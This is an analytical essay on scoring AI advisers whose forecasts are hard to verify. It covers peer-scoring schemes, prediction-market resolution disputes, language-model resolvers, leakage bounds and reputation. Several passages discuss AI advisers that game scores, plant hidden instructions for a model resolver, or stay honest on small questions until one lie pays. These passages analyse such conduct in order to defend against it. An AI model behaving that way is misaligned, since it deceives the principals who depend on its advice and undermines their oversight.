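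A second study did use two teams that graded each other. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies. The teams agreed closely on how many lives each policy would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 deaths without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. Both teams had drawn on published epidemiological models and news reports, so their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy. Later research was broadly consistent with their low ranking of bans on large gatherings, but less so with their high ranking of a stay-at-home order.

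The incentive wasn't perfect either. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although they put the average difference at only 15%.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock extend the method to judgements that aren't about events, such as how insightful an explanation is. The company could use it to grade the adviser's reasons.

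### A market whose last forecast is the outcome

Reciprocal scoring keeps the two teams apart, so neither can learn from the other. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which forecasters take turns and see all the earlier forecasts. After each turn, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecast then serves as the outcome, because the last forecaster has the most information. If someone changes the market's forecast from q′ to q and the last forecast is r, the payment is

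r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

This is the improvement in log score, averaged as if the event had probability r, the last forecast. Suppose an adviser raises the forecast that patching would have worked from 50% to 70%. The adviser gains 0.17 if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

If everyone reports honestly, a forecaster's best guess about the last forecast is her own current belief, since she can't predict which way new information will move it. But she might exaggerate, because later forecasters learn from her report and two confident forecasts that agree score better than two hesitant ones. To prevent this, the market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and scores only those with enough people after them to outweigh their influence. A market designed for an average of 20 scored forecasters and five on a flat fee would have a 4% (1 in 25) chance of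 closing after each forecast.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. Forecasters wouldn't profit by all repeating the same number, since a forecast that matches the previous one earns nothing. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, don't mind risk and start from the same beliefs. Each must also bring some new information that is independent of the others' given the true answer. The paper leaves testing the market on real people to later work.

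The independence condition would be hard to meet with AI advisers. If the company asked 25 copies of one model, the last copy would add little information to the first's, and a mistake in their training data could affect the whole market. Della Penna proves that, in a standard model of advisers with redundant information, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as redundancy grows if the scores depend on a shared final record. Scoring each adviser against a record compiled without its own report avoids this.

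### What happens when people play these games

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for schemes of this kind is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Some results are encouraging, though. In one study he reviews, scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. Scoring people this way is useful for catastrophes, because an adviser who expects to be paid only if the company survives has an incentive to say that bankruptcy is impossible.

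In another experiment, online workers played a simple game that paid them according to how their reports compared with other players'. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. Coordinating was easy in this game because telling the truth took no effort and players could learn over many rounds.

Many of the apparent successes came from experiments that mostly tested whether participants believed the researchers, who usually told them that honesty would maximise their pay without explaining the payment scheme. Such assurances wouldn't work on an AI system trained directly on its scores, because it would learn to give whatever answers scored highest, true or not.

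### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

The main objection to all these designs is that they reward the adviser for predicting what a judge will say, even when the judge is wrong. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two people for labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

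A biased judge can turn this loss of detail into bad advice. Suppose the company's reviewers tend to favor new systems. The adviser puts the chance that patching is the sounder plan at 70%, but the chance that the reviewers will say so at only 30%. Forecasting 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while forecasting 70% gives a worse score of 0.37. The adviser therefore forecasts 30%, and the company rebuilds. A better forecaster of the reviewers would repeat their mistake more reliably, and warning the company about their bias would not improve its score.

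For example, doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs for extra heartbeats. An adviser asked at the time to predict a medical panel's verdict on these drugs would probably have scored well by forecasting approval, years before the CAST trial showed they were dangerous.

One reply is to choose a better judge, which works when mistakes come from haste or missing documents, as they often do in checks of historical claims. The company can test for such mistakes by giving some reviewed cases a second, longer review. If the adviser can predict which way the longer review will change the verdicts, the shorter review is biased and the company should stop using it as the target. More time wouldn't have helped the heart panel, because the evidence it needed didn't exist yet.

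Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from judges with strong records. That is reasonable for questions like those on which the judges earned their records. The company could test its reviewers by giving them old projects from other firms with the results hidden. If they approved far more rebuilds than had succeeded, it would know that they tend to approve too many. This test can't reveal errors that never affect a measurable result, or errors about unprecedented situations.

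The company can also ask the adviser for two probabilities, one that the reviewers will approve the plan and one that the plan is actually sound. If the adviser predicts the reviewers well but disagrees with them, its disagreement may point to something they missed. Nobody can score the second answer, so the company shouldn't act on it alone, but a large gap between the two probabilities is a good reason to investigate before deciding. The gap won't appear if the adviser and the reviewers make the same mistake, which is a particular danger when both are AI systems trained on much the same text.

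For some questions, the objection doesn't apply because the principal wants to know the judge's opinion itself. Suppose the company's directors want to know how they would rank reliability against independence from a supplier after a week of discussion. The adviser can forecast their conclusion, and the directors can hold the full discussion for one such question in twenty.

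## Who decides whether a prediction came true?

Suppose the rebuilt payment system is unavailable for 80 minutes in the last quarter of 2027, and 30 of those minutes are planned maintenance. If the resolver counts maintenance as downtime, the system has missed its 66-minute target, and an adviser that gave it a 90% chance of meeting the target gets a Brier score of 0.81. If the resolver leaves maintenance out, the system has met the target with 16 minutes to spare, and the adviser's score is 0.01.

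Prediction markets are the best place to watch such disputes, because traders lose money on rulings they disagree with and complain in public.

### A late disclosure and the word "permanent"

In early June 2026, traders on Polymarket argued over whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, had sold any bitcoin before 31 May. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), some traders said that Strategy had sold before the deadline and disclosed it afterwards in a filing with the US financial regulator. The contract resolved "no". If those traders were right about the date, someone who gave the sale a 90% chance was right about Strategy but still got a Brier score of 0.81.

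A larger dispute followed within days. Traders had bet on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. Under the rules, the agreement had to state that "military hostilities between the two countries have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise signal a lasting end to them. Temporary agreements didn't count. Around 14 June, the two governments announced a memorandum that could be described as either permanent or temporary. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports that it declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" and committed both sides to reach a final agreement within 60 days.

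The date was also in dispute. The rules required an official signing or public confirmation from both governments. President Trump formally signed the document on 17 June, and told reporters that day, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them." Supporters of "yes" pointed to his earlier statement that the deal was complete and to confirmation from Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

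The contract resolved "yes". Traders had put $177 million into the 15 June version and $479 million into all the versions with different deadlines. Some of the losers threatened to sue. The memorandum soon collapsed, and Trump declared it over by early July, according to Frances in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%*.

The collapse doesn't prove the ruling wrong, because traders were betting on what the agreement would say, not on how long the peace would last. But the ruling is of little use to a principal who wanted to know whether the peace would last. If a shipping company's adviser had given a permanent deal a 10% chance, the company would have recorded a score of 0.81 against the adviser, even though following the advice would have been wise.

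Other disputes have been about the meaning of a single everyday word. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with more than $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed over whether that was a suit. The final ruling was "no".

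The source used to resolve a question can also fail, as one did for Bosse and colleagues during a government shutdown. A platform may change a question's meaning by clarifying it after forecasts have been made. Polymarket routinely issues "clarifications" to prevent disputes. If the payment company decided in mid-2027 that maintenance counts as downtime, it could ask for a new forecast under the clarified rule and score the old one only if both readings gave the same result.

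### An in-house team, a platform's staff, or token holders

Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, rules on how its own markets resolve. According to Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), an operations team checks outcomes against sources named in advance, such as official statistics and league results, and refers ambiguous cases to an Outcome Review Committee. Traders know who is responsible, but they have to trust one firm. Kota adds that the approach doesn't scale to thousands of simultaneous markets.

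Metaculus also leaves rulings to its own staff, who can annul a question that nobody can fairly resolve. Kalshi did something similar after the rapper Cardi B danced on stage at the 2026 Super Bowl. It essentially gave refunds, while the dance counted as a performance under Polymarket's contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

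Refunding bets on an annulled question is fair to bettors, but annulment can distort an adviser's track record. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 projects a 78% chance of success and 70 succeed. If the company annuls ten of the 30 failures because the criteria were unclear, the success rate among the remaining 90 is about 78%, and the overconfident adviser looks well calibrated.

Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a separate system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the answer.

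1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond.
2. Anyone may challenge the proposal during a set period of between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. If a dispute goes to a vote, token holders argue on the chat platform Discord and then vote over two to four days. Each token carries equal weight, so someone with a thousand tokens has a thousand times the influence of someone with one.
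4. The side with more tokens wins, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of theirs.

The penalty is meant to push UMA voters towards the truth, but like the forecasters who grade each other, they earn more by matching the majority, even when it is wrong.

### Voters who have bet on the answer

UMA's voters can rule on their own bets. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal compared blockchain records with Polymarket data for the previous year and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

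James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA, replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to UMA votes and that UMA spreads authority across a transparent system instead of giving it to one decision-maker.

The Journal's figures show that voters with a stake in a result had the opportunity to influence it, but not how often they changed it. One such voter among hundreds may not matter. The figures may also understate the problem, because most voters are anonymous and can bet from accounts that nobody has linked to them. Polymarket's 0.2% is reassuring about ordinary contracts, but less so for a principal whose important questions are likely to be disputed.

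Whether the penalty deters a dishonest vote depends on how many tokens the voter holds. Suppose a voter has a bet that pays $50,000 on a "yes" ruling, thinks the right answer is "no", and would forfeit $1,000 for voting with the minority. Voting "yes" is profitable if it has more than about a 2% chance of changing the ruling. A small holder's vote almost never has that high a chance. A holder with 16.7% of the votes, the largest share in the Iran dispute, decides the result whenever the other votes split more evenly than 60 to 40.

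That share comes from Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300 on the Iran contract and analysed the vote. He found that seven of the 565 voters controlled 50.3% of the votes, and all seven voted "yes". He also linked at least three wallets that voted "yes" to bets on "yes". But The Block reported partway through the vote that more than 99% of voting power supported "yes". If that proportion held to the end, about 98% of the remaining votes also went to "yes", so the seven didn't overrule everyone else. Smaller holders may have followed them to avoid the penalty, which would make the near-unanimous vote poor evidence that "yes" was correct.

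Traders could also bet on the vote itself. As 杨, in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, points out, the Iran contracts stayed open for trading during the dispute.

A voter known on Discord as Scout defended ruling on his own bets. He had sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a start-up that votes on behalf of token holders who pool their tokens, until it dismissed him in April over allegations of market manipulation, which he denies. He told the Journal that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while bettors do proper research. He may be right about the effort, but bettors do their research to win the vote. A resolver who is paid a fixed fee for a documented investigation also has a reason to do the work, but no reason to prefer either answer.

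### Language models as resolvers

A language model can rule on whether a prediction came true. Kota cites an accuracy of about 90% for UMA's experimental bot, at a cost of roughly half a cent per ruling. Accuracy varies greatly by subject. A single-model system from Chainlink Labs, which works on supplying outside data to blockchains, was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84–85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency.

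Kota tested whether several models resolve questions better than one. Kota gave GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared their answers with Kalshi's rulings.

| Method | Agreement with Kalshi |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Separate answers, weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Answers after the models debated | about 76% |

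Voting got only about 12 more questions right than the best single model because the models tended to make the same mistakes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. If three models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 90% of the time.

Debate did worse than any single model. Kota attributes this to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped human judges, but those judges were choosing between two opposing cases and didn't have to defend an answer of their own.

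The models also did best on well-documented subjects. Accuracy was above 92% for sports and finance and below 67% for cryptocurrency and company news, the category closest to the payment company's questions. Disagreement or low confidence among the models was a useful warning sign. When all three gave the same answer with high confidence, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.87% of the time. This implies that the weighted vote was right only about 71% of the time on the remaining 53%.

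These figures probably understate what current systems can do. The models were small or old, and they couldn't search further when the supplied pages were inadequate. Bosse and colleagues' agents, which used stronger models, got about 95% of rulings right, though the questions were written to be easy to resolve.

Disputed questions should be harder to resolve than undisputed ones. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 Polymarket cases that users had disputed and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final ruling in 89.58% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%. The two OpenAI models tested did worse, at 78.38% and 71.43%.

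The score measures agreement with UMA's rulings, so a model would lose marks for correctly rejecting a bad one. Models could also have used later information despite being instructed not to. Even a model that obeyed might have found traders' arguments or market prices that showed which way the vote was likely to go. The study lacks a simple baseline, such as always answering "no".

Wen and colleagues then tested whether models could predict which events would be disputed. They mixed 549 disputed events with 549 undisputed ones and showed four models only the rules and dates. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and caught only a third of the disputed events. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports, and less from unclear wording. However, the models may have been bad at spotting unclear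 wording. The Iran contract does fit the researchers' explanation, because its rules defined "permanent" and the dispute came from a document that nobody had anticipated.

A resolver's mistakes also change what an adviser should say. Suppose 5% of rulings are wrong in each direction and the adviser gives an event a 1% chance. The chance that the resolver says it happened is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%

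The adviser's best-scoring forecast is therefore 5.9%, not 1%. The company's safeguard against losing its transaction history is worth buying if the probability of loss is above 0.25%, so an error rate like this would make forecasts on that question useless.

### When the adviser and the resolver are alike

If the company uses one model as both adviser and resolver, it is likely to interpret unclear criteria the same way in both roles. Suppose it doesn't count planned maintenance as downtime. As adviser, it gives the rebuild a 95% chance of meeting the target. The system then has 50 minutes of outages and 30 of maintenance. As resolver, the model counts only the outages and records that the system met the target, so the adviser gets an almost perfect score of 0.0025. If the directors care about every minute in which customers can't pay, the score should have been about 0.90.

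This can happen without either copy intending it. Della Penna notes that separate calls to the same model can share biases and context, and cites research in which language models judging texts favoured their own. Switching to another developer's model helps less than one might expect, since the three models in Kota's study each came from a different developer and still had strongly correlated errors.

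The adviser's own writing can cause further trouble if the resolver reads it. A confident report might persuade a model to accept a doubtful reading of the evidence, much as confident models won over correct ones in Kota's debates. A report could even contain hidden instructions to the resolver. The adviser might also help to write the criteria or summarise the server logs. All of these are forms of answer-key influence, an adviser's power to affect the ruling by which its own advice is scored. (An adviser that changes how the payment system actually performs is influencing the event, which is a separate problem.)

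The company can check for a shared misreading by having people rule again on a random sample of questions. If the adviser's lead over its rivals shrinks under the human rulings, some of that lead came from reading questions the way the resolver does.

### How much influence honesty can survive

A ban on all influence would be self-defeating, because the purpose of advice is to change what the company does. Della Penna's solution is to separate two things that a report can affect. It may shape the decision, but once the decision is fixed, it should have no further effect on the ruling that determines the adviser's pay. (He calls that ruling the label.)

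Real systems leak, so he works out how much leakage is tolerable. The comparison is with a reference process, meaning a way of reaching the ruling that never uses this adviser's report. Honest advice remains the adviser's best strategy if

m > D + 2Lε

- m is the reward for honesty: the least that any dishonest report would cost the adviser in expected pay if the reference process made the ruling.
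- D is the adviser's interest in the decision, the most it could gain outside its pay by changing what the principal does.
- L is the largest amount by which a different ruling could change the pay for the same report.
- ε is the leakage, the largest gap between the actual process and the reference process in the probability of a ruling. A gap of ten percentage points is 0.1.

Suppose the company will rebuild if traffic seems likely to exceed the old system's capacity next year. The company will see the traffic whether or not it rebuilds. The adviser may answer only "20%" or "80%", and it gets a fixed fee minus $100,000 times its Brier score. Its actual estimate is 20%, but its developer would earn $10,000 from a rebuild, so D is $10,000.

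An honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and a report of 80% has one of 0.52. Lying therefore costs $36,000, which is m. For either report, the Brier score is 0.04 if the ruling goes the adviser's way and 0.64 if it doesn't, so L is $60,000. If the leakage is 0.1, the condition is

$36,000 > $10,000 + 2 × $60,000 × 0.1 = $22,000

It holds, so the adviser does best by telling the truth.

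The formula includes a factor of 2 because leakage can hurt an honest adviser and help a dishonest one at the same time. Suppose the company's resolver returns "yes" ten percentage points too often, whatever the adviser writes. The honest report of 20% loses $6,000 in expected pay, and the false report of 80% gains $6,000. The cost of lying therefore falls from $36,000 to $24,000, a drop of exactly the $12,000 that the formula allows for. Della Penna proves that no smaller multiple would be safe in every case.

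If the leakage were 0.25, the right-hand side would be $40,000 and honesty would no longer be guaranteed. The company could restore the guarantee by multiplying the pay by any number greater than 1.67, provided that the developer's $10,000 stayed the same. But higher pay also raises the profit from a manipulated ruling, and once leakage reaches 0.30, no level of pay guarantees honesty.

Random checks work better. If the company uses the reference process for a randomly chosen share p of rulings, leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. With leakage of 0.25, the share has to exceed

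1 − ($36,000 − $10,000) / $30,000 = 13.3%

so an independent ruling on one question in seven would be enough. As with random reviews of recommendations, the draw must not depend on the adviser's report.

The example allowed only two answers because an adviser that can state any probability can shade its forecast slightly and lose almost nothing. In that case m is effectively zero and the condition always fails, so the company can rule out only large lies. With the same pay per point, a $10,000 interest and leakage of 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the adviser won't profit from misreporting by more than about 55 percentage points. Smaller lies may also be unprofitable, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

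To estimate leakage, the company can run the resolver repeatedly with and without the adviser's report, keeping everything else the same. If the share of "yes" rulings rises from 20% to 30%, leakage is at least 0.1. This works even if the company never designed a reference process. Della Penna proves that running the resolver on a report drawn at random, in place of the real one, gives a reference with at most twice the leakage of the best possible one. Testing can't prove that leakage is small, since an untested report might have a larger effect. To guarantee a limit, the company has to build it into the design, for example by keeping the report away from the resolver.

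The result is a theorem about incentives, and Della Penna leaves experiments with language models to future work. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the resolver is right or fair. A reference process can use the wrong meaning of "permanent" even if the adviser has no influence over the process.

### Many advisers and one shared record

A simple model puts numbers on Della Penna's warning about paying advisers according to a shared record of their own reports. In it, k advisers each observe the same yes-or-no fact, each is right with probability p, and the record takes the majority view. One adviser's report changes the record only if the other k − 1 are evenly split, and the chance of that is

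C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((k − 1)/2)

where C counts the ways to choose half of the other advisers. If pay depends only on the shared record and the true state of the world, the reward for honesty can't exceed this chance times the largest possible difference in pay.

The alternative is to pay each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others, leaving out its own report. The reward for honesty is then (2p − 1)(2μ − 1) times the payment for agreeing, where μ is the chance that the majority of the others is right. With advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the rewards as a share of the largest possible payment are:

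| Advisers | Paid on the shared record (at most) | Paid on the others' majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 21 | 0.031 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.000013 | 0.40 |

With 101 advisers and a maximum payment of $10,000, an adviser gains at most 13 cents by being honest when scored on the shared record and about $4,000 when scored against the majority of the other advisers. Under the shared record, an adviser therefore has a reason to lie if its developer would earn even a dollar from a rebuild.

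Leaving out an adviser's own report protects the ruling only if the other reports are independent of it. If one developer supplies all 101 advisers, the other 100 may share the excluded adviser's interest in a rebuild.

### Safeguards for the payment forecast

The Strategy dispute is a reason to set one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. The company could count any outage between 1 October and 31 December 2027 that the monitoring service reports by 31 March 2028. A December outage that came to light in January would then count.

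No definition would have anticipated everything in the Iran memorandum, so the company also needs a plan for conflicting evidence. It can have the resolver score the forecast under each reasonable reading. If the adviser beats its rivals under all of them, the dispute doesn't affect who gets the next contract. If the ranking depends on the reading, the company should record the question as uninformative, so that annulled failures don't disappear from the track record. For a decision about peace, it would also help to forecast something closer to what the principal cares about, such as whether either side will attack the other in the next six months.

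UMA's experience suggests that people with a stake in the answer should not decide it. At the payment company, these people include the managers who approved the rebuild and the adviser's developer. The company could name outside engineers before the forecast is made, pay them the same fee whichever way they rule, and require them to give their reasons in writing.

Kota's results support using language models for the easy cases. Models from different developers should rule separately, without debating, and people should decide any question on which the models disagree or lack confidence. If there were three questions a week and the models were unanimous as often as in Kota's tests, people would have to decide about 83 questions a year. They should also re-check a few of the unanimous rulings, because about one in fifty was wrong even in the tests.

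Della Penna's condition is a reason to give the resolver the criteria and the monitoring data but not the adviser's report. The drawback is that the resolver may not learn of a real error in the data that the adviser knows about. The company can let the adviser submit corrections to a separate reviewer, who checks them against the original logs and passes only the corrected figures to the resolver.

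## Can an adviser earn trust on easy questions and mislead on important ones?

Even if outside engineers rule correctly on every prediction, the payment company can still trust the wrong adviser. An adviser may have a good record only because most of its questions were easy, without anyone intending this. A well-informed adviser may also answer small questions honestly so that the company will believe a later lie that benefits the adviser more.

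### A record full of easy questions

Suppose the company asks its adviser every day whether the payment system will be down for more than an hour tomorrow. The true chance is 1% and the adviser says 1%, so its expected Brier score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The company also asks 100 hard questions with even odds. The adviser knows nothing about them and always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. After 900 daily questions and the 100 hard ones, its average is

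(900 × 0.0099 + 100 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.034

A rival that answered only the hard questions scored 0.18. Its average looks five times worse, but it did better on the only questions both advisers answered.

Calibration doesn't reveal that a record is padded with easy questions either, and it can favour the less useful forecaster. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but far more useful, yet has only a slightly better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). The difference is clearer if we treat the conclave as one event, because the second forecaster gave the winner ten times the probability that the first did.

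Public benchmarks can also draw too heavily on one source. In one set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict. An average score on such a set mostly reflects performance on the questions that were easiest to produce in bulk.

A developer can make a record look even better by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it enters 16 equally skilled versions of a model in a contest of 100 hard questions and advertises only the best one. If luck independently moves each version's average score by about 0.022, the best version will look about 0.04 better than it is. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse and recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each.

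### Adjusting for difficulty

The simplest adjustment compares each adviser with a rule that always gives the usual frequency for that type of question:

Skill = 1 − (adviser's score / rule's score)

The rule scores 0.034 on the first adviser's questions, so that adviser has no skill. It scores 0.25 on the rival's, so the rival's skill is 1 − 0.18/0.25 = 28%.

An adviser's measured skill depends on how the company sorts the questions. The event happens in 5.9% of all 1,000 questions. If the company treats them as one type, it compares the adviser with a rule that always predicts 5.9%, which scores 0.056. The first adviser's skill then appears to be 39% instead of zero, although it could only distinguish the easy questions from the rest.

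A statistical model can estimate difficulty from the scores themselves:

Score = adviser's effect + question's difficulty + chance

The model can then compare advisers that answered different questions through others that answered both sets. But it treats an adviser's advantage as the same on easy and hard questions, and easy questions leave little room for one. No adviser can beat the rule by more than 0.0099 on the daily outage question, whereas the rival beats it by 0.07 on the hard questions. An excellent adviser that had answered only outage questions would therefore look mediocre.

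A fixed question set needs fewer assumptions. The company writes the questions, every adviser answers all of them on the same day, and any adviser that skips one gets the rule's score for it. The company should keep the results on hard questions separate. If the rival's forecasts were all about 76% or 24%, around 41 hard questions would be enough to put it two standard errors ahead of an adviser that always says 50%. The company should also write new questions for each round so that developers can't tune a model to the old ones.

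### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

An adviser that knows nothing about the subject can appear calibrated even when none of the questions are easy. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever happens. According to *Calibeating*, this result casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise.

An adviser can do this using only its own past results. Suppose it rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10%. So far, events it gave 30% have happened 36% of the time, and events it gave 40% have happened 33% of the time. For the next event, it picks randomly between 30% and 40%. If the event happens, a forecast of 40% improves the adviser's record and a forecast of 30% worsens it. If the event doesn't happen, the reverse is true. If the adviser picks each forecast with the right probability, these effects cancel on average, so large errors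 don't build up.

The adviser can always find either a forecast on target or a neighbouring pair like this one. Events given a 0% chance can't happen less often than forecast, and events given 100% can't happen more often, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between. The method works against any sequence of events, as long as nobody can set the outcome after seeing the adviser's random choice.

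Later work by Alvaro Sandroni, Wojciech Olszewski and others extended the result far beyond calibration. Shmaya proves it for every "Borel" test, a mathematical class that includes practically any test someone would use. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys these results, in which a forecaster can pass a test by knowing only how the test works.

The argument uses game theory, treating the test as a game between Nature, which chooses the probabilities of events, and a forecaster who wants to pass. If the forecaster knew the probabilities, she could pass by reporting them, because a fair test shouldn't fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Under suitable conditions, the minimax theorem implies that she can pass without knowing them, because some random mixture of forecasts will pass with high probability whatever Nature chooses.

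These theorems apply when someone tests one forecaster at a time, on forecasts made step by step, with a test that almost never fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Changing those conditions can restore the test's power. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test of complete probability models that an ignorant forecaster can't pass by this kind of randomising. To give a complete model for twelve monthly yes-or-no questions, an adviser would have to state in advance what it would forecast after every possible run of earlier results. That takes 4,095 probabilities, which would be hard for a person to supply but easier for an AI system.

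Comparing forecasters is more practical. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes cross-calibration, which checks how often events happen for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one adviser always says 50%, while another says 75% half the time and 25% the other half. Both could be calibrated when tested separately. But if events happen 25% of the time when the second adviser says 25%, the first adviser's 50% was wrong in those cases. About 16 such cases would be enough for the gap between 50% and 25% to reach two standard errors.

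Feinberg and Stewart prove that an adviser who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run, whatever the other advisers say. If such an adviser takes part, an ignorant adviser will fail, except under a set of true probabilities that is small in a technical sense. The theorem sets no fixed limit on how long this will take.

A stricter version of the test usually prevents two ignorant advisers from both passing, though it also fails some experts. This safeguard works only if the advisers randomise independently. If they coordinate their random choices, they can act as a single adviser and both pass, and copies of one AI model might coordinate easily.

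Comparing ordinary Brier scores also usually exposes the ignorant adviser, because its forecasts may be calibrated but won't separate likely events from unlikely ones unless past results help. None of these tests is designed to catch an adviser that knows the truth and reports it until lying becomes worthwhile.

### Honest until a lie pays

Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists five reasons people might listen to someone who is trying to change their minds. One is that the speaker cares about a reputation for competence or honesty. A principal that can't verify advice and doesn't know whether the adviser shares its interests has to rely heavily on reputation.

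*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so the other person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, they then benefit from exploiting that reputation. An enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to have more opportunities later (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987, *Reputation Pays*).

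A simple calculation shows when cashing in pays. Suppose an adviser gains 1 in every period in which the company trusts it, and values each period's gain at 95% of the previous one's. If a lie would end that trust for good, the adviser stands to lose

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19

The adviser therefore gains by lying only if the lie brings in more this period than honesty would, by over 19 times the value of one period's trust. If the company's trust is worth $10,000 a month to the developer, keeping it is worth $190,000 in future business. A supplier's offer of $150,000 for a false recommendation wouldn't tempt the developer, but $300,000 would.

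Lying is more tempting because the company may never discover it. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss falls to $38,000, so even a developer that stood to earn $50,000 from a rebuild would gain by lying. Lying also becomes more tempting near the end of a contract. With only six more months to come, the remaining business is worth about $50,000 even if discovery is certain, and in the last month it is worth nothing. Developers usually have more to lose than a single model does, because a scandal could hurt sales of later models.

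Trust can also make lying more tempting. When a company lets an adviser with a good record make larger decisions, the adviser has more to gain from a lie.

This reasoning depends on what the adviser wants. A firm that sells advice wants future income, but it is much less clear whether, or how much, an AI system values being trusted later. A system that cared only about one large outcome might have no reason to stay honest once it had the chance to influence that outcome.

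### What a run of successes reveals

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is deceptive, and that a deceptive adviser would answer every small question exactly as an honest one would. If S is the chance that an honest adviser would produce the record the company has seen, Bayes' rule gives

P(deceptive | record) = 0.1 × S / (0.1 × S + 0.9 × S) = 10%

S cancels, so the suspicion stays at 10% however many times the adviser succeeds. The record shows that the adviser can forecast, but not that it will be honest when the stakes are higher.

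A good record does help rule out careless deceivers. Suppose the 10% chance that the adviser is a deceiver consists of a 7% chance of one that would eventually lie about something small and a 3% chance of one that would wait for an important question. A long clean record rules out the first kind, which lowers the chance of a deceiver to 0.03/0.93, or about 3%, but a longer record won't lower it further.

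Even after the important lie, the company may not know that it was deceived. Suppose the adviser knows that a rebuild has a 40% chance of meeting its target but says 90%. If the rebuild fails, the company's suspicion rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

because an honest 90% forecast would also fail one time in ten. If the rebuild succeeds, which is 40% likely, the suspicion falls to about 5%, and the liar is more trusted than before. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend Sobel's model to uncertain information of this kind. They find that dishonest insiders can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

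An excellent reputation may even make lying more likely. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) model a sender, such as a health agency, that always wants people to take precautions against infection, while people want to take them only when the risk is high. The agency may be a mostly honest type that follows a fixed policy, or a strategic type that lies when it benefits from lying. Its reputation is the probability people assign to it being the mostly honest type.

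With some illustrative figures, suppose the risk is high 30% of the time, the mostly honest type gives a false warning in 20% of low-risk periods, and the reputation is 95%. Even if the strategic type always gives a false warning, the overall chance of one in a low-risk period is only 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100% = 24%. After a warning, the chance that the risk is really high is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.24) = 64%

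so people should still take precautions. If the warning proves false, the reputation drops to 79%.

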